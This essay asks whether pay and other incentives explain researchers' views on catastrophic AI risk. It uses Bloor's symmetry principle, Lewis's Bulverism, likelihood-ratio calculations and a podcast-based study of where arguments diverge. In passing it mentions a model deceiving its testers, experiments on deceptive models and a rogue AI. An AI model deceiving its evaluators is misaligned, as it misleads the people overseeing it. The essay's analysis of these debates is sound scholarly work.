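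One grant for a critical paper is much less attractive than a steady job. A researcher who believes in catastrophic risk can find an organisation that will pay her to work on it for years, whereas one who doesn't will usually want to work on something else. Few people make a career of arguing that a danger is small. A student who looks into the subject will therefore find more and better-prepared arguments for concern than against it, even if the sceptics are right and every funder is fair-minded.

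## The two sets of explanations put to the same tests

People who argue about AI risk often use incentives to explain only their opponents' views. Roman Yampolskiy traces skepticism to salaries and stock options, while David Sacks calls Anthropic's warnings a strategy for capturing regulators. Either explanation can sound convincing until someone asks what a safety researcher gains by believing in the danger, or what a venture capitalist gains by calling the warnings a ploy.

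### Bloor's symmetry principle

David Bloor, a sociologist of science at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a rule against this habit in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1991, first published in 1976). Under his symmetry principle, explanations of why people hold beliefs should use the same kinds of cause for true and false beliefs, and for rational and irrational ones.

Shahryari (2021), in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, uses the philosopher Imre Lakatos to illustrate the approach Bloor opposed. Lakatos thought historians should explain as much of science as they could as a series of rational steps, and use psychological and social causes only for the rest. On this approach, scientists who were right followed the evidence, while those who were wrong had political, religious or financial motives. Bloor objected that the causes a historian finds then depend on her own judgment of the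 theory. The dispute over AI is still unsettled, so anyone who explains one side by its reasons and the other by its pay has already assumed which side is right.

In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor says he wants "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. Critics have often taken him to mean that all beliefs are equally good, but he replies that his rule makes no sense unless some are false. The rule also allows different beliefs to have different causes, and a given cause to be stronger in some cases than in others. A coroner considers illness, accident and violence for every death, and still finds that most people died of illness. One could likewise look for the influence of pay, self-image and friends on both sides of the AI dispute, and find a lot of it on one side and very little on the other. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes Bloor's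 remark that social causes work together with other types of causes.

One objection is that good reasons also cause beliefs. If a woman takes an umbrella because she saw rain through the window, her social class adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, if a researcher became worried after watching a model deceive its testers, what she saw may fully explain her worry, without any reference to her salary. Incentives would then matter only where people lack good reasons, which is roughly what Lakatos thought.

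Bloor agrees that reasons cause beliefs, but he calls them "a species of social causes". In his view, observations support a theory only in combination with background assumptions. Scientists learn those assumptions from their community, and the community's interests help to maintain them. He told Briatte that it was "completely indefensible" to read his work as saying that scientists ignore evidence.

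The reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 illustrate his point. Yoshua Bengio took GPT-4's better reasoning as a sign that human-level AI might be close. Yann LeCun could acknowledge the same improvement but had much less reason to change his mind, because he already thought language models were a dead end.

Shahryari points out a problem with Bloor's answer. If reasons are social causes, then a historian who explains the Edinburgh anatomists by their reasons and the phrenologist George Combe by his ambition has used the same kind of cause for both, and Bloor has no grounds to object. This is a real problem for Bloor's theory, but AI researchers can be compared without solving it, by looking for both reasons and interests in both groups.

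### Judging a belief by its origin

Even if every study showed that researchers dismiss AI risk because of their pay, it wouldn't follow that AI is dangerous. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, describes this mistake as judging whether a claim is true solely by its origin.

C. S. Lewis made fun of a version of this mistake in a 1941 essay that he later expanded as "Bulverism". His invented character Ezekiel Bulver, aged five, hears his father make a point about triangles and his mother reply that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he need never refute anybody, since he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis compares testing a belief to checking a bank balance. If a man believes he has plenty of money, Lewis argues, we have to do the sum to find out whether this is wishful thinking,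 and the man's psychology becomes interesting only if the sum comes out wrong.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) test the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They write out its premises and check each one separately, without asking what its supporters stand to gain. One premise is that such talk increases investment in AI. They find no evidence for this, and suggest that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. One member of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but that does not weaken the point about ChatGPT.

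Lewis's advice is hard to follow when nobody can establish whether a belief is true. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that a belief's origin affects its credibility when there is little independent evidence for it. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to link smoking to cancer, and the tobacco industry later used this history against smoking bans. The history doesn't weaken the case against smoking, because the independent evidence is overwhelming. But if a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you would sensibly take him less seriously, even though he could be right.

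Boudry borrows the term "off-track" for a process that produces beliefs regardless of whether they are true. The friend's delusions are off-track because he would suspect the CIA even if his suspicions were false. The influence of a salary would be off-track too if it led an engineer to think AI was safe whether or not it was.

Claims about catastrophic AI risk can be only partly checked, which places them somewhere between the smoking and tapped-phone examples. Anyone can check a theorem about power-seeking or repeat an experiment on a deceptive model, so the motives of the people who produced it hardly matter. But when a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5% or 25%, much of that estimate rests on judgement that outsiders can't retrace. To that extent they have to trust the researcher, so it is reasonable to ask whether something unrelated to the truth is influencing the estimate.

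### The five tests side by side

The marks in this table apply to the claim that incentives produce each group's view, not to the view itself.

| Test | Machine learning researchers' dismissal | Safety researchers' concern |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar people | Contradicted: company and university researchers gave the same median chance of extinction, 5% | Untested: safety leaders' median was 25%, but the comparison group was not similar |
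| Change of incentive | Untested: LeCun sounded the same after leaving Meta, but no study has followed ordinary researchers | Untested: no study has followed people into or out of safety work |
| Private against public views | Supported: Jacob Coxon says senior company staff express more fear in private than in the press | Untested: no study has compared safety researchers' public and anonymous estimates |
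| Statements against interest | Contradicted: 1,171 frontier company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Untested: Jessica Taylor and Katja Grace have argued against parts of the case for alarm, but there is no count |
| Documents | Supported: a Google manager told authors to "strike a positive tone" | Untested: the evidence consists of interviews and essays, not funders' files |

Selection alone could produce a gap like the one between 25% and 5%, so the gap doesn't by itself support the incentive explanation of concern. A fair comparison would be with people who were equally worried when they were students but took other jobs. Company and university researchers are better matched, since Grace's team found them all through the same conferences and journals.

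Coxon's testimony supports only part of the incentive explanation, because colleagues who choose milder words in public aren't denying the danger. If incentives also shaped what safety researchers say, they would have to sound more worried in public than in private. A nonprofit's director, for example, might put the risk at 25% in an appeal to donors and at 5% when talking to a friend. The summit's organisers published answers only from people who agreed to publication, so an anonymous survey of the same people would be a useful check.

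Most people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* probably risked much less than Daniel Kokotajlo did by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement, so the signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity than their number suggests. A safety researcher would speak against her own interest by saying that the risk is negligible, and Taylor and Grace didn't go that far. Anyone who did would probably leave the field, and people would then count her as an outside critic, so such statements could look rarer among safety researchers than they are.

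The documents from Google and OpenAI show pressure, but not pressure to deny catastrophic risk. The lack of similar documents about safety funders may only reflect where people have looked. Reporters have obtained company papers, and the lawsuits of autumn 2026 target AI companies, so any new files will probably come from the companies as well. A funder's file would also be hard to interpret. If it showed that a grant officer had rejected an applicant for putting the risk at one in a million, that would look like pressure to conform, but few people would pay someone to prevent a disaster he doesn't expect.

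All five marks for safety researchers are "untested", which doesn't count in their favor. Surveys have covered thousands of machine learning researchers, but the evidence on safety researchers comes mostly from small groups and people's own accounts.

### How far to discount an interested witness

Someone who suspects researchers of bias still has to decide how much weight to give their views. A calculation with invented numbers helps. Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low, and every researcher either dismisses it or warns about it. Researchers with no stake in the answer dismiss the risk with probability 0.8 if it is low and 0.3 if it is high.

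A dismissal is then about 2.7 times as likely (0.8 ÷ 0.3) if the risk is low as if it is high. This number is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another. Someone who first thought high and low risk equally likely should put the chance of low risk at 73% after hearing one dismissal.

Now suppose that a share *b* of researchers would dismiss the risk regardless, because of their pay, their pride or anything else unconnected with the truth. The rest behave as before. The ratio becomes

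(*b* + 0.8(1 − *b*)) ÷ (*b* + 0.3(1 − *b*)).

The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose disinterested researchers warn with probability 0.7 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low, so their warnings favour high risk by a ratio of 3.5. Let *b* be the share of researchers who would warn whatever the risk.

| Share who would say it regardless | Ratio for a dismissal | Chance of low risk after one dismissal | Ratio for a warning | Chance of high risk after one warning |
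|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 73% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 1.4 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 51% | 1.05 | 51% |

If half of all researchers would have said the same thing anyway, the testimony loses most of its force. If nine in ten would have, a listener learns almost nothing from it. But the ratio never falls below 1, so however biased the speakers are, a dismissal can't become evidence that AI is dangerous, nor a warning evidence that it is safe. People who quote Upton Sinclair about salaries sometimes seem to want a stronger conclusion than the calculation supports.

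The calculation also shows how discounting only one side skews an estimate. Suppose a listener starts at even odds and hears one dismissal and one warning. If she trusts both fully, she should put the chance of high risk at 57%. If she trusts the warning but assumes that half of the dismisser's colleagues would dismiss the risk regardless, she gets 72%. If she trusts the dismissal and discounts the warning in the same way, she gets 35%. Discounting both gives 51%. The 37-point gap between the two one-sided estimates comes entirely from her choice of which statement to discount.

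Testimony against the speaker's interest keeps its full weight as evidence. If half of a company's researchers would dismiss the risk whatever the truth, any warning must come from the other half, who respond to the evidence, so the ratio for that warning is still 3.5. By the same reasoning, the ratio for a safety researcher's statement that the danger is small is still 2.7, even if most of her colleagues would never say so. This only works if the listener has correctly identified the speaker's interest. If warnings help to sell AI, as Michael Serazio argues, an executive's warning should be discounted too.

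The real value of *b* is unknown, but the survey data give a rough limit for company pay. In Grace's 2023 survey, about 42% of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. The limit assumes that the share among university researchers was also 42%, and that company researchers were the same except that pay led some of them to answer below 5% regardless. If this group made up more than about 14% of company researchers, more than half of company researchers would have answered below 5%, and their median would have been below 5%. Their median was not that low, so on these assumptions the group is smaller than that. The limit applies only to anonymous answers from people who took part, not to public statements or to biases that professors share.

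A high *b* doesn't require self-interest. All 59 people who let the summit's organisers publish their answers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, so a listener learns little from hearing that one of them is worried. A reporter who rings LeCun because she needs a skeptic likewise learns little from his skepticism. Both speakers may be completely honest, but their views were largely predictable from how the listener came to hear from them.

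The number of researchers who dismiss the risk can also mislead. Ten independent dismissals would together favour low risk by a factor of more than 25, even if half of all researchers would dismiss the risk regardless. But ten researchers who trained in the same departments and read the same papers are not independent. If they all dismiss the risk because they think language models are a dead end, their combined testimony is about as strong as the case for that belief.

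### Disagreement over premises

Such shared beliefs suggest an alternative to both incentive explanations. Researchers may disagree about the danger simply because they disagree about how AI will develop. If a researcher thinks human-level AI will never exist, that belief explains why she isn't afraid of it, even if she has no financial incentive to dismiss the risk.

The London survey gives some support to this idea. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. (These figures look too low to cover both categories, which made up 3.4% and 4.0% of all answers. They fit existential risk alone much better.)

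A fivefold difference is large, but 95% of the people who expected AGI still named something else. Belief in AGI can help explain who worries most about catastrophe, but not why so few people do. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that their comparison can't establish cause and effect. They also didn't define AGI, so two people who both called it inevitable may have meant different machines.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points where arguments diverge. They used AI models to break down guests' arguments in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast, which often covers AI, into conclusions and premises. The models also filled in premises that guests had left unstated. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. They then compared optimists with pessimists in pairs to find "root" disagreements,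 which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots of the disagreements, forecasts 25.7%, present-day facts 19.0% and values only 11.1%. Facts supplied 38.6% of the guests' premises, but the guests disagreed about them half as often as that share would suggest. The method can find disagreements about values where they exist, since values accounted for about a third of the disagreements in the podcast's arguments about AI companions.

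LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treated human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what current systems can do. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones much as a spam filter does. He also thought breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligent machine to perpetual motion, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a century or more, and nobody gets a second try after an extinction. They therefore differed over whether safety work can keep pace and whether the world could recover from a serious failure.

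These premises are enough to lead them to opposite conclusions. Yampolskiy's claim that stock options explain skeptics' views may still be true of LeCun, who was at Meta when he gave the interview, but the disagreement can be explained without it. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months discussing AI risk. Those experts hardly converged, and their disagreement again came mainly from forecasts and ideas about cause and effect, not from morals.

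The podcast is a better guide to commentators than to the field. People who agree to talk about AI for hours have usually worked out an argument, whereas many machine learning researchers have given the subject little thought. Inattention isn't a disagreement over premises, so this explanation leaves it untouched. The comparisons also number in the thousands but come from only 193 conclusions, so one guest's argument counts many times. (Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. They also had two people review 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them.)

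### Whether incentives shape the premises

Incentives could still explain a disagreement over premises, because people may adopt premises that suit them. Koçak and colleagues analysed what speakers said but made no claim about why they said it. Bloor would expect interests to influence premises like these, the background assumptions that determine what counts as evidence.

LeCun rejected language models long before he founded a company on that premise, so the company can't have caused his belief. It could still make the belief harder to give up. If language models kept improving until most other researchers no longer thought them a dead end, he would have to admit to his investors that they had funded a mistake.

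An incentive that works through premises could also make some engineers more afraid of AI, the opposite of the effect Yampolskiy describes. Frontier company employees have a motive to believe that AI will become extremely powerful, because that premise raises the value of their shares, and the belief can lead to fear as well as enthusiasm. The London data fit this pattern, since the researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

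A professor who has spent a career on an alternative to language models has a motive to believe that language models will soon stop improving, a belief that makes catastrophe seem remote. Likewise, an employee of a safety nonprofit that prepares for superintelligence has a motive to believe that superintelligence is coming soon. Either could defend the belief sincerely without ever thinking about the incentive behind it.

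The pattern of disagreement on the podcast can't show how often this happens. Motivated reasoning should have the most influence where the evidence is least conclusive, which would produce many disputes about forecasts and causes and few about present facts. But honest people also disagree most where the evidence is least conclusive, so they would produce the same pattern.

Forecasts could help test these explanations because they can eventually be checked against results. Suppose researchers from frontier companies, universities, start-ups and safety nonprofits all predicted how AI systems would score on a list of tests over the next year, with prizes for accuracy. If interests shape their premises, each group should err in the direction that suits it, with frontier staff and safety researchers expecting too much progress and professors with rival methods too little. Larger prizes should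 also shrink these errors by giving people more reason to be accurate. If the groups merely have different information, their errors should have no consistent link to what they stand to gain.

This would work much less well for beliefs about cause and effect, the largest source of disagreement on the podcast. Next year's test scores won't show whether defensive AI systems could undo the damage done by a rogue one. Researchers could stage contests between attacking and defending systems, but LeCun could say that a defeated defender was badly designed, and Yampolskiy could say that a defeated attacker wasn't yet clever enough.
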